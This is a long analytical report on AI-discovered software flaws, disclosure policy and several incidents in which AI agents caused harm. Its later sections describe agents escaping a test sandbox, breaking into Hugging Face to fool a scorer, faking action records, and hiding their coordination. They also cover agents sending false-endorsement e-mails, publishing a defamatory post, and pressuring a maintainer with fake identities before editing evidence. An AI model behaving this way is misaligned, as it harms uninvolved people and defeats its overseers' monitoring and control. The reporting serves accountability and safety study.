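PHP's developers published 15 CVE entries between July and October 2026, according to @IT. They also had to read and reject more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

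Other projects have had the same trouble. The file-transfer tool curl ended its bug bounty in January 2026. Reports to OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, rose from about 9 to about 70 a month. If each report took two hours to check (an invented figure), the work would have grown from 18 hours a month to 140, close to a full-time job. Duplicate reports flooded the private security list for Linux, the operating system on most servers, as one would expect when many people run similar AI tools over the same code.

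The number of real flaws is rising as well. According to The Indian Express, VulnCheck, an American firm that tracks attacks, found that the number of flaws discovered had doubled in a year, partly because of AI. Maintainers can't dismiss the many reports they receive as spam, because the next one may describe a real flaw, as Calif's did.

AI companies now also find and report flaws in other people's software. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) announced rules for such reports, reasoning that more capable AI would make them necessary. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), reports normally include steps to reproduce the flaw, and a security engineer reviews every report that an automated system produces before OpenAI sends it. PHP's developers would have received far fewer bad reports if everyone with an AI tool had followed the review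 rule.

The policy doesn't commit OpenAI to a publication deadline. OpenAI usually waits for the maintainer's consent, but it may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, or if the maintainer doesn't respond or is unlikely to act. This is easier on volunteers than Project Zero's 90-day deadline, but it puts less pressure on a project that can't reach a decision, as PHP couldn't for two years. OpenAI also reserves the right to depart from the policy, so maintainers can't hold the company to it.

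Well-meant searches also add to maintainers' work. In about a month, the PHP Foundation's security team scanned more than 300 of the most downloaded PHP packages and reported hundreds of possible flaws to their maintainers, according to the foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026). Nearly a hundred public fixes followed, probably in part because the team also found people to help maintainers who needed it.

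### Why secrecy is harder to keep

Three groups reported related flaws in PHP within two weeks, and at least two of them used AI models. Criminals with similar tools could have found the flaws too. OpenAI believed that AI had found them before attackers did, but the attempt on Amazon's decoy came four days before the fix. Whoever made it may have learned of the flaw through a leak from inside the response or found it independently.

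The risk of a leak also grows with the number of organisations told. If each of 20 organisations independently has a 1% chance of leaking (an invented figure), the embargo fails 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰). With 100 organisations, it fails 63% of the time. A flaw in a language that runs most websites has to be shared with many organisations, so Project Zero's objection to early sharing is strongest for the flaws where sharing does the most good.

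Even the title of a public code change can reveal an undisclosed vulnerability. PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) gives the example "fix SQL injection in login handler". Attackers can now act on such hints much sooner. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, says in UA.News' *OpenAI model helped identify a vulnerability in PHP* that the gap between a public demonstration and its use in attack tools has shrunk from a month or two to hours or days.

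The PHP developers needed 71 days to fix the flaws, even with OpenAI's help. A 45-day limit would have expired on 25 September with no fix ready, while a 90-day limit would have lasted until 9 November. The PHP case therefore doesn't support Tom's Hardware's conclusion that AI has made the 90-day limit pointless. The time attackers need has fallen much faster than the time a careful repair takes, and no choice of deadline can close that gap. More people to write and test repairs would narrow it, as would protection that takes effect before the patch does. Cloudflare's filters, for example, went live about nine hours before publication, including for non-paying customers.

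### Stenberg's doubt

Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl's development, doubts that the flaws AI finds are as dangerous as people might assume from their number. He told Reuters that they tend to be exotic bugs that attackers would struggle to use. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, expects a couple of years in which "every single week it's going to feel like the sky is falling", though he thinks the clean-up will be worth it.

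For the first few weeks the evidence favoured Stenberg. An attacker needs to know the exact version and build of PHP on the target server, which makes it difficult to attack millions of different servers. Hunt.io, a firm that tracks attackers, had seen aggressive attempts but no working tool by the evening of 22 October. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro reported millions of attempts and only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

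Later reports count against him. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Check Point had traced attacks on its own security gateways back to 30 October, and that some of the attacks installed back doors and destructive tools. Gateways of the same model and version all run the same build of PHP, so an attack that works on one should work on the others. Suspected Chinese hackers also used the flaws to enter a network affiliated with the US government, according to Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026).

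Stenberg was therefore right that a free-for-all would not follow, but a patient, well-funded attacker may still use a flaw that is too awkward for ordinary criminals. Daniel estimates that attackers have historically used 5–6% of known flaws, and he sees no sign of that share rising. But if the number of known flaws doubles from 50,000 to 100,000 and attackers still use 5% of them, defenders will face attacks on 5,000 flaws instead of 2,500.

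### What would help maintainers

Gold Eagle, the US government's clearing house for software vulnerabilities, could help most with duplicate reports. If five people found the same flaw, it could send the maintainer one report. It could not have made PHP's stalled decision or written the repair. It would also give the US government early knowledge of serious flaws, and foreign maintainers may worry that US intelligence agencies would use them. MeriTalk's account of the American bodies involved in the PHP case does not mention Gold Eagle, so the case does not test it.

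Industry coalitions supply labour as well as reports. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a programme in which engineers check findings before maintainers see them, then help write patches and tests. The security firm Trail of Bits does much of this work. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counts 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects in the first week. Maintainers still have to read all of these, about six per project. Curl has nevertheless joined, according to Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet*, although its maintainer Stenberg is among the best-known critics of AI-written reports.

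OpenAI gains publicity for its models from every flaw the programme finds, and after the PHP case it offered $1 billion in subsidised access to its security tools. The PHP Foundation asked instead for lasting money for experienced engineers. In PHP's case the foundation was right about the need, because PHP's developers had known for two years where the fault was but lacked time and a way to decide.

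Making more AI companies CVE Numbering Authorities would help maintainers less. OpenAI assigns identifiers to security flaws in its own products, which saves others that paperwork but doesn't help PHP's maintainers. Its policy also excludes jailbreaks and other faults in a model's behaviour, which are most of what this new kind of finder knows best.

### The EU's reporting duties

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital parts, and under its text, the reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn ENISA and a national CSIRT within 24 hours, send them a fuller notification within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The duties cover products already on the market, so a company selling firewalls in the EU would have had to report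 attacks like those on Check Point's gateways.

The Act doesn't cover programmers who publish free software without trying to make money from it, or people who contribute code to a project that someone else is responsible for. It places lighter duties on open-source stewards, which are organisations that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. The PHP Foundation is probably one. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development, but they can't be fined. The article that creates these duties applies only from 11 December 2027.

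From that date, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must also tell whoever maintains it and share any repair it has written. This could help maintainers more than the reporting deadlines, because companies that have used their work for free would have to send back finished code. It could also bring another wave of reports, because a company must report a flaw even if it has no repair to share.

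### Patching a server through its own flaw

More than half of the 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched in November, according to figures from the security firm Censys reported by Cybernews. Many of them run versions of PHP that the project no longer updates, though it did publish fixes for three older versions this time. OpenAI has asked whether governments or operators should use a vulnerability to repair systems that they own or have authority to manage but can no longer access as administrators. It also imagines permanent scanning of the whole internet that would either alert a site's owner or patch the site itself.

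An owner who breaks into her own server can authorize the break-in herself, but she still faces technical problems. The PHP attack corrupts memory, so a failed attempt may crash the site. A successful attempt runs code with PHP's own permissions, which on a well-configured server don't allow it to replace PHP, so she might need a second flaw to finish the repair. An intruder may also have got in before her, and the patch wouldn't remove them. Restoring the site on a new server would usually be safer, and breaking in makes sense mainly when she can't do that in time.

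Fixing strangers' servers raises different issues. In 2003 someone released Welchia, a worm that entered Windows computers through a known flaw, removed the Blaster worm and installed Microsoft's patch. Its traffic also clogged networks. The FBI was more careful in 2021, when it obtained court permission to delete back doors from hundreds of American e-mail servers without first asking their owners. It removed only the files it had identified and left the patching to the owners.

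The best argument for patching servers, rather than only alerting their owners, is that an unpatched server can be used to attack other people. But whoever patches it cannot know what else runs on the machine. An update that is harmless on a blog could stop a hospital's appointment system, and the hospital would not know why. A court order at least names someone responsible for the damage. Without one, or a law that does the same, the scanning OpenAI imagines should go no further than alerting owners.

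## The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform lets people share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call this control incident the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company's systems on their own.

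The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability and asks it to turn that vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see how well its models could hack. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be attacked in the way the test requires. Many agents therefore had an impossible task and looked for ways to cheat. They got out of the test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the JFrog program that OpenAI used to supply them with software packages.

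### From the first alert to the August reports

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to agents probing its research network; staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over its Artifactory server, and shuts the server down |
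| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A second attack, on OpenAI's own network, sets off an alert |
| 20 July | The companies discover the connection, and OpenAI stops the test |
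| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| Late July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to the company's source code, but the change never went into use. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed related to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

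### The victim's response

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a fairly standard response. The team closed the flaws that let the intruder in, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked stolen credentials. It brought in outside forensic specialists, reported the attack to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens. Hugging Face published the disclosure three days after the attack ended.

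Hugging Face's team had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze and first gave them to commercial AI models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines. The team says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that using its own machines kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

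OpenAI's first statement confirms that Hugging Face was using open models for its reconstruction when the two companies connected. No outsider has checked how much time this saved. Hugging Face concludes that defenders should have an open model ready. That is sound advice, since a responder can't spend the first night of an attack trying to get requests through a provider's filter, though it also suits Hugging Face's business, which depends on sharing open models. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models under a programme for trusted defenders, which would have helped more if it had been in place before the attack.

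SANS, a security training organisation, adds two details from a debrief by an unnamed victim whose account matches Hugging Face's. The team had not checked the open model for hidden behaviour before trusting it with the investigation. It had also received alerts during the attack, but "they did not rise to the right level". Each one looked minor by itself, and the agents broke in over a weekend. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring did find the intruder, as the company's disclosure says, but the agents were inside for about two and a half days. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

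### How the two companies found the connection

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Neither company knew then that OpenAI's agents were the intruders.

The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' attack on OpenAI's network. While investigating it, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them after its own breach, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. The programmer Simon Willison reconstructed this exchange from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

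If the companies had compared their evidence on 17 July, they might have found the match three days sooner. Hugging Face had already removed the intruder, so it would have gained little. The earlier match would have been more useful to OpenAI, whose agents obtained administrator control of part of the company's research network on 19 July.

OpenAI (2026) said in its statement of 21 July that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This accurately describes the alert of 19 July, but it gives too favourable an impression of how OpenAI learned about the attack, which Hugging Face had announced three days before that alert. Several state attorneys general wrote in a letter published by the Pennsylvania Attorney General (2026) that OpenAI identified its own agents only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't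 realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* gives the same order of events.

It is less clear when OpenAI itself told the authorities. On 23 July The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had informed federal agencies, but the FBI declined to comment. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that state law arguably did not require a report.

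### What OpenAI stopped, and what it let run

On 20 July OpenAI stopped the running ExploitGym tests and blocked new ones. It also cut its research environment off from the internet, disabled 311 repositories the agents had used to exchange messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down everything running on the family of unreleased models behind most of the attack, though they found one more version on 29 July. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it.

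The attack on Hugging Face had ended a week before OpenAI acted. Hugging Face had removed the agents from its systems, and many of them had stopped running on 12 July for reasons the outside investigators could not determine.

OpenAI's agents had also used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and OpenAI said it would notify the services' owners. It reported the flaws in Artifactory to JFrog, which was normal coordinated disclosure even though its agents had found them while attacking OpenAI's own server. Willison (2026) noticed in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with eight CVE entries.

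The timing of the first report to JFrog is harder to defend. OpenAI sent it on 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, and on 8 July its agents were on the internet through a different flaw. OpenAI had fixed the first flaw without dealing with the behaviour that led agents to find it.

Earlier, in late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June responders traced suspicious network activity to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other systems, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some of the signs could have led to an earlier response. It adds that its current monitoring would have alerted its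 security team more than a day before the breach, but outsiders can't test this claim.

OpenAI's tools raised an alert two weeks before the breach, but the people who responded misjudged what it meant. If they had found an unknown person in the same server, they would probably have assumed it was an attack and shut the server off. But they knew the intruders were models in a test designed to make them hack, so the hacking looked normal.

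### The investigators OpenAI invited

OpenAI's outside advisers included CrowdStrike, a security company, which helped check the technical findings. OpenAI also invited three researchers to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an unusually full account of the terms on which they worked.

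On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the design of the test had contributed.

The researchers were supposed to spend two days at OpenAI. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent parts of six days there. They began with about 285 transcripts of what individual agents had thought and done, and finished with about 1,300. They also received 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and spoke at some length to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on what the company gave them. To check for omissions, they picked 100 messages at random, looked for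 their senders among the transcripts, and concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat.

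The investigators also found from the transcripts that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how to fool an automated scorer. The agents had worked out how to generate the test's answers within hours of finding one another, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained an answer the wrong way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. These findings corrected the accepted explanation, which OpenAI had given in July, that its models wanted the test's solutions. Hugging Face had drawn a similar conclusion in a timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

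The evidence has two weaknesses. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained faked records of the agents' actions. The fakes that were found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. They also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Three people with six days to study transcripts of this length probably had no better option, but another team should repeat the analysis with a different developer's model.

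OpenAI paid no fee for the investigation but provided free use of its models, which Wijk and colleagues value at about $400,000. It could remove any non-public information from the report except the scope and general terms of the work. The private version contained over 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that concern about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders influenced some of their drafting decisions. They stand by their findings, but the admission shows the weakness of an investigation that depends on the goodwill of the company being investigated.

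The agreement excluded the misbehaviour in training since May and the attack on OpenAI's own network after 13 July. It also excluded the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned repairs. The 27 June decision to let the test continue fell within the period the investigators could examine, but they were not asked to judge it, so the public knows about it only from OpenAI.

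Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, objected to these limits in a letter to OpenAI, complaining of "hand-picked investigators" with supervised access and a restricted period to study. He is right about the scope, but he gives OpenAI too little credit for supplying more data when the investigators asked for it. Still, nobody else can check the investigators' work without the transcripts.

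### What uninvited experts contributed

Other experts began work immediately, using only the companies' public statements. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for more details, and a company spokesperson promised to publish a technical report.

The most useful contribution was probably a set of questions that Arnold and Llerena credit to the researcher Stephen Casper. He asked how secure the test environment had been, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how their safeguards differed from those of released products and how hard it had been to regain control. The August reports answered much of this, but OpenAI's report omits the prompt it gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues summarise the prompt as saying that agents had to use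 the specified vulnerability and would fail if they did anything else. Outsiders still need the exact text to judge whether the wording encouraged cheating.

Security professionals tried to draw lessons for other companies. Hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) before its release on 27 July. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argued that the main lessons were old ones, such as isolating systems that run other people's code and watching for misused credentials. That advice would help a company in Hugging Face's position, but it offers little guidance for a developer whose own test goes wrong.

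Speed was the volunteers' main advantage. Willison published his timeline on 7 August, almost three weeks before the official reports. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach tracked how both companies' accounts changed and argued that dated corrections are a sign of honest reporting. But people working from public statements inherit any mistakes in them. Early commentary repeated the claim that the agents were after the test's answers, and it took someone with access to the transcripts to correct it.

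### Breaches at other developers

Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed earlier breaches in tests of their own models. By early August, *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* was describing "a series of AI breakouts" (Coleman, 2026). By then OpenAI had also admitted that its models had used leaked credentials to enter a few other accounts during unrelated tests.

These disclosures make it unlikely that the attack on Hugging Face was an isolated failure at one careless company. They also suggest that OpenAI's announcement made it easier, or more necessary, for competitors to speak up, although the timing alone can't prove it. METR has since recorded 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.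 Most were presumably far less serious than a break-in at another company, and the count depends on what developers choose to reveal.

### Official inquiries

American politicians started asking questions within days. On 31 July the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing and expressed concern that OpenAI had failed to detect the attack as it happened. A separate letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar demanded the logs and called for hearings. OpenAI missed the deadline of 24 August for its internal records and handed over some of them a week later, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

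Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation with a letter dated 9 September. He called OpenAI's decision to keep testing "reckless" and set a deadline of 1 October for answers to 16 questions, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). That reply doesn't answer Hawley's complaint, which was partly about what OpenAI had redacted.

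The states have gone further because their attorneys general can take a company to court. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had broken consumer protection law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. He wants a court order and a penalty of up to $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation proved.

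California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The larger figure is not a count of successful attacks, and no court has tested the claim. If the claim is accurate, it shows that investigators or litigants can obtain information through a subpoena or lawsuit that invited researchers can't, since OpenAI had kept the wider pattern of incidents outside the researchers' remit.

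TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports that Bonta also argues the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI ran models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July will probably be central to that argument. OpenAI can answer that nobody intended the attack and that it responded to the July alert by shutting down the server and changing the credentials, but it restarted the tests two days later.

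### When the attacker is another company's experiment

Hugging Face could expel the agents, change its credentials and warn its users without knowing who had attacked it. These steps are the same whether an intrusion comes from a criminal gang or from an experiment.

Unlike a criminal gang, OpenAI could stop the attack and hand over its records when asked, and those records even included the agents' reasoning. But Hugging Face could not ask for this help until it knew whom to call, and OpenAI did not know it could help. Response teams already circulate lists of clues, such as server and account names, after an attack. If every large developer had an emergency contact who checked these lists against the logs of its own tests, the contact might find a match within hours. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could pass the lists on, so that a small organization that was attacked would get the same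 help even if it had no contacts at OpenAI or Google.

An operator that cooperates with an investigation has a conflict of interest, because the evidence that explains the attack may also prove the operator's negligence. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The investigators OpenAI invited could not run the main model, which the company said was unavailable even to its own researchers, and their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI also removed some details of the model's training from the investigators' published report to protect its intellectual property. A confidentiality agreement could protect genuine trade secrets, provided that the investigators, not the company, decided which questions to ask.

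Someone must also have the authority to stop a test before the cause is clear. Under the rules in OpenAI's August report, responders have that authority for the most serious alerts, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. California's complaint describes what may have been an early test of this rule. On 20 September, an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. The complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours before anyone intervened.

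## Incidents caused by independent researchers and hobbyists

People outside government and the large developers have caused incidents without meaning harm. Some were testing a defence, and others wanted to see what an AI agent would do if left alone. The damage was far smaller than in the Hugging Face breach, but it also affected strangers who had not agreed to take part.

### Flawed patches for Linux

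In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota knowingly sent flawed patches to the maintainers of Linux. They wanted to learn whether someone could slip a vulnerability into an open-source project by hiding it in a patch that looked useful, which they called a "hypocrite commit". Each patch appeared to fix a small bug but introduced a worse one, such as letting the system use memory it had already released. The researchers used false identities and planned to reveal the flaw as soon as a maintainer approved a patch, before anyone added it to Linux.

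The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts four such patches, one of which was valid. None got past review. A report quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* counts five patches from two false accounts. The fifth was probably an ordinary fix sent from the wrong account.

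The researchers did not ask the university's ethics board for approval beforehand because they thought they were studying a process, not people. When they later asked, the board agreed that this was not research on human subjects and exempted it. I find that decision hard to defend, because the researchers deceived maintainers and took up their time, and the result depended on how those maintainers judged each patch.

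On 6 April 2021 the university's researchers submitted five more patches, which the university describes as poor but honest. The maintainers suspected another experiment. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, banned contributions from the whole university. The Linux Foundation demanded a full list of the flawed patches and the withdrawal of the paper, which a leading security conference had accepted. The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper. According to It's FOSS, Kroah-Hartman replied that the university had to meet the Foundation's demands before it could start to regain trust.

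The ban also affected people at the university who had nothing to do with the project, and it created work for the maintainers. The Foundation's technical advisory board re-reviewed 435 contributions linked to the university, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. Assuming, for illustration, that each review took half an hour, the work would have taken about 218 hours, or more than five working weeks.

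The researchers had asked a worthwhile question. In 2024 a programmer discovered that someone had spent years winning a volunteer's trust to plant a back door in xz, a compression tool used on most Linux systems. But the Minnesota team could have asked a senior Linux developer for permission without telling the reviewers, as companies do when they test their staff with fake phishing e-mails. The advisory board later recommended an internal review process for patches and a guide to best practice, written with researchers' help, according to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*.

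### The AI Village e-mails

AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents with their own computers and a shared group chat pursue goals that people set for them. Sage, an American non-profit, started it in April 2025. On 25 December that year, Sage gave the agents the goal "Do random acts of kindness."

An AI Village agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank famous programmers by e-mail. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs its steps from the project's public transcripts. The agent found the address of Rob Pike, co-creator of the Go programming language, in the record of a code change on GitHub. About six minutes later, it had sent him six paragraphs of praise. Pike responded with a furious public post. According to AI Village's summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation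 Email*, the agents interpreted their goal as sending hundreds of unsolicited e-mails to famous programmers.

Sage had not told the agents to e-mail anyone, but it had given them e-mail accounts and had seen this behaviour before. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two weeks in which Claude agents tried to send about 300 e-mails to charities and games journalists. The agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen e-mails arrived. Most of the e-mails contained false claims. Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, had turned down a tool the agents built, but the agents told other organisations that Heifer had validated it and was using it worldwide. These earlier e-mails were arguably worse than the thank-you notes, because they attributed a false endorsement to a real charity.

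Sage stopped the e-mails itself after the complaints. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, said the team had told the agents in their prompt not to send unsolicited e-mail, and should probably have done so sooner. He also defended the experiment as a way to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals, though Gizmodo was somewhat scornful of this defence. Sage seems to have faced no consequences beyond the criticism.

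### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. According to Willison (2026), an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to it in February 2026, in response to an issue labelled as suitable for newcomers. Shambaugh closed the proposal because matplotlib requires a human who understands the change to be involved in any new code.

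The account belonged to an AI agent named MJ Rathbun. It ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. The agent searched Shambaugh's past work and the wider internet, then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says the agent presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

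The operator then came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment" in a statement that Shambaugh published. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported comments from maintainers, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, though one line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", presumably a slip for "did not".

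A text file set out the agent's personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it "Don't stand down", but also told it not to be an asshole or leak private information, and nothing in the file resembled a jailbreak. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. His best evidence is the account's activity. With help from a reader, he found that the account worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. However, the operator could have sent the agent messages at any time, and nobody else has seen the full logs.

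Even if the operator's version of events is true, it doesn't explain why the agent ran for another six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down and asked GitHub to preserve its account as a public record. The account then stopped posting. The operator gave what Shambaugh considered a half-hearted apology but remained anonymous, so critics could not name the person responsible. By contrast, when the news site Ars Technica published quotes from Shambaugh that its reporter's AI tool had invented, both the site and the reporter publicly accepted responsibility.

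### A maintainer who refused an agent's code

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caused a similar incident in July 2026. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

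Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This rate is a poor estimate of how often it would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs affected one another. One agent had left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had created.

In the most serious run, an agent tried to complete the exercise by putting malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files to try to get them to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment.

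AISI does not say whether the maintainer was paid, but nobody had hired them to contain a government experiment. Like the Minnesota researchers, the agent used false names and bad code, although no one at AISI had planned the deception. In both cases, the maintainers' ordinary caution protected the software's users.

AISI's security team noticed the incident on 28 July because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI blames several of its own choices, including task instructions that in some runs led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. It also had no live monitoring built for the exercise. But in other runs, the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. AISI has not established whether the agent understood that the people were real, and it expresses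 the same doubt in its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026).

AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had contacted. It says it knows of no resulting harm. It plans an outside review by METR, whose scope is not yet settled. It declined interview requests from Scientific American. AISI disclosed more than the matplotlib operator, but like OpenAI, it is helping to decide what the people investigating it may examine.

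### The sanctions available

| Sanction | Who imposes it | What it requires | Use in the four cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from a project | Maintainers | An account or institution they recognise | Linux banned the University of Minnesota |
| Removal from a platform | The platform's owner | A breach of its terms | GitHub helped remove the AISI agents' material |
| Research ethics | Universities, employers and publishers | Power over the researcher's work or career | The Minnesota researchers withdrew their paper |
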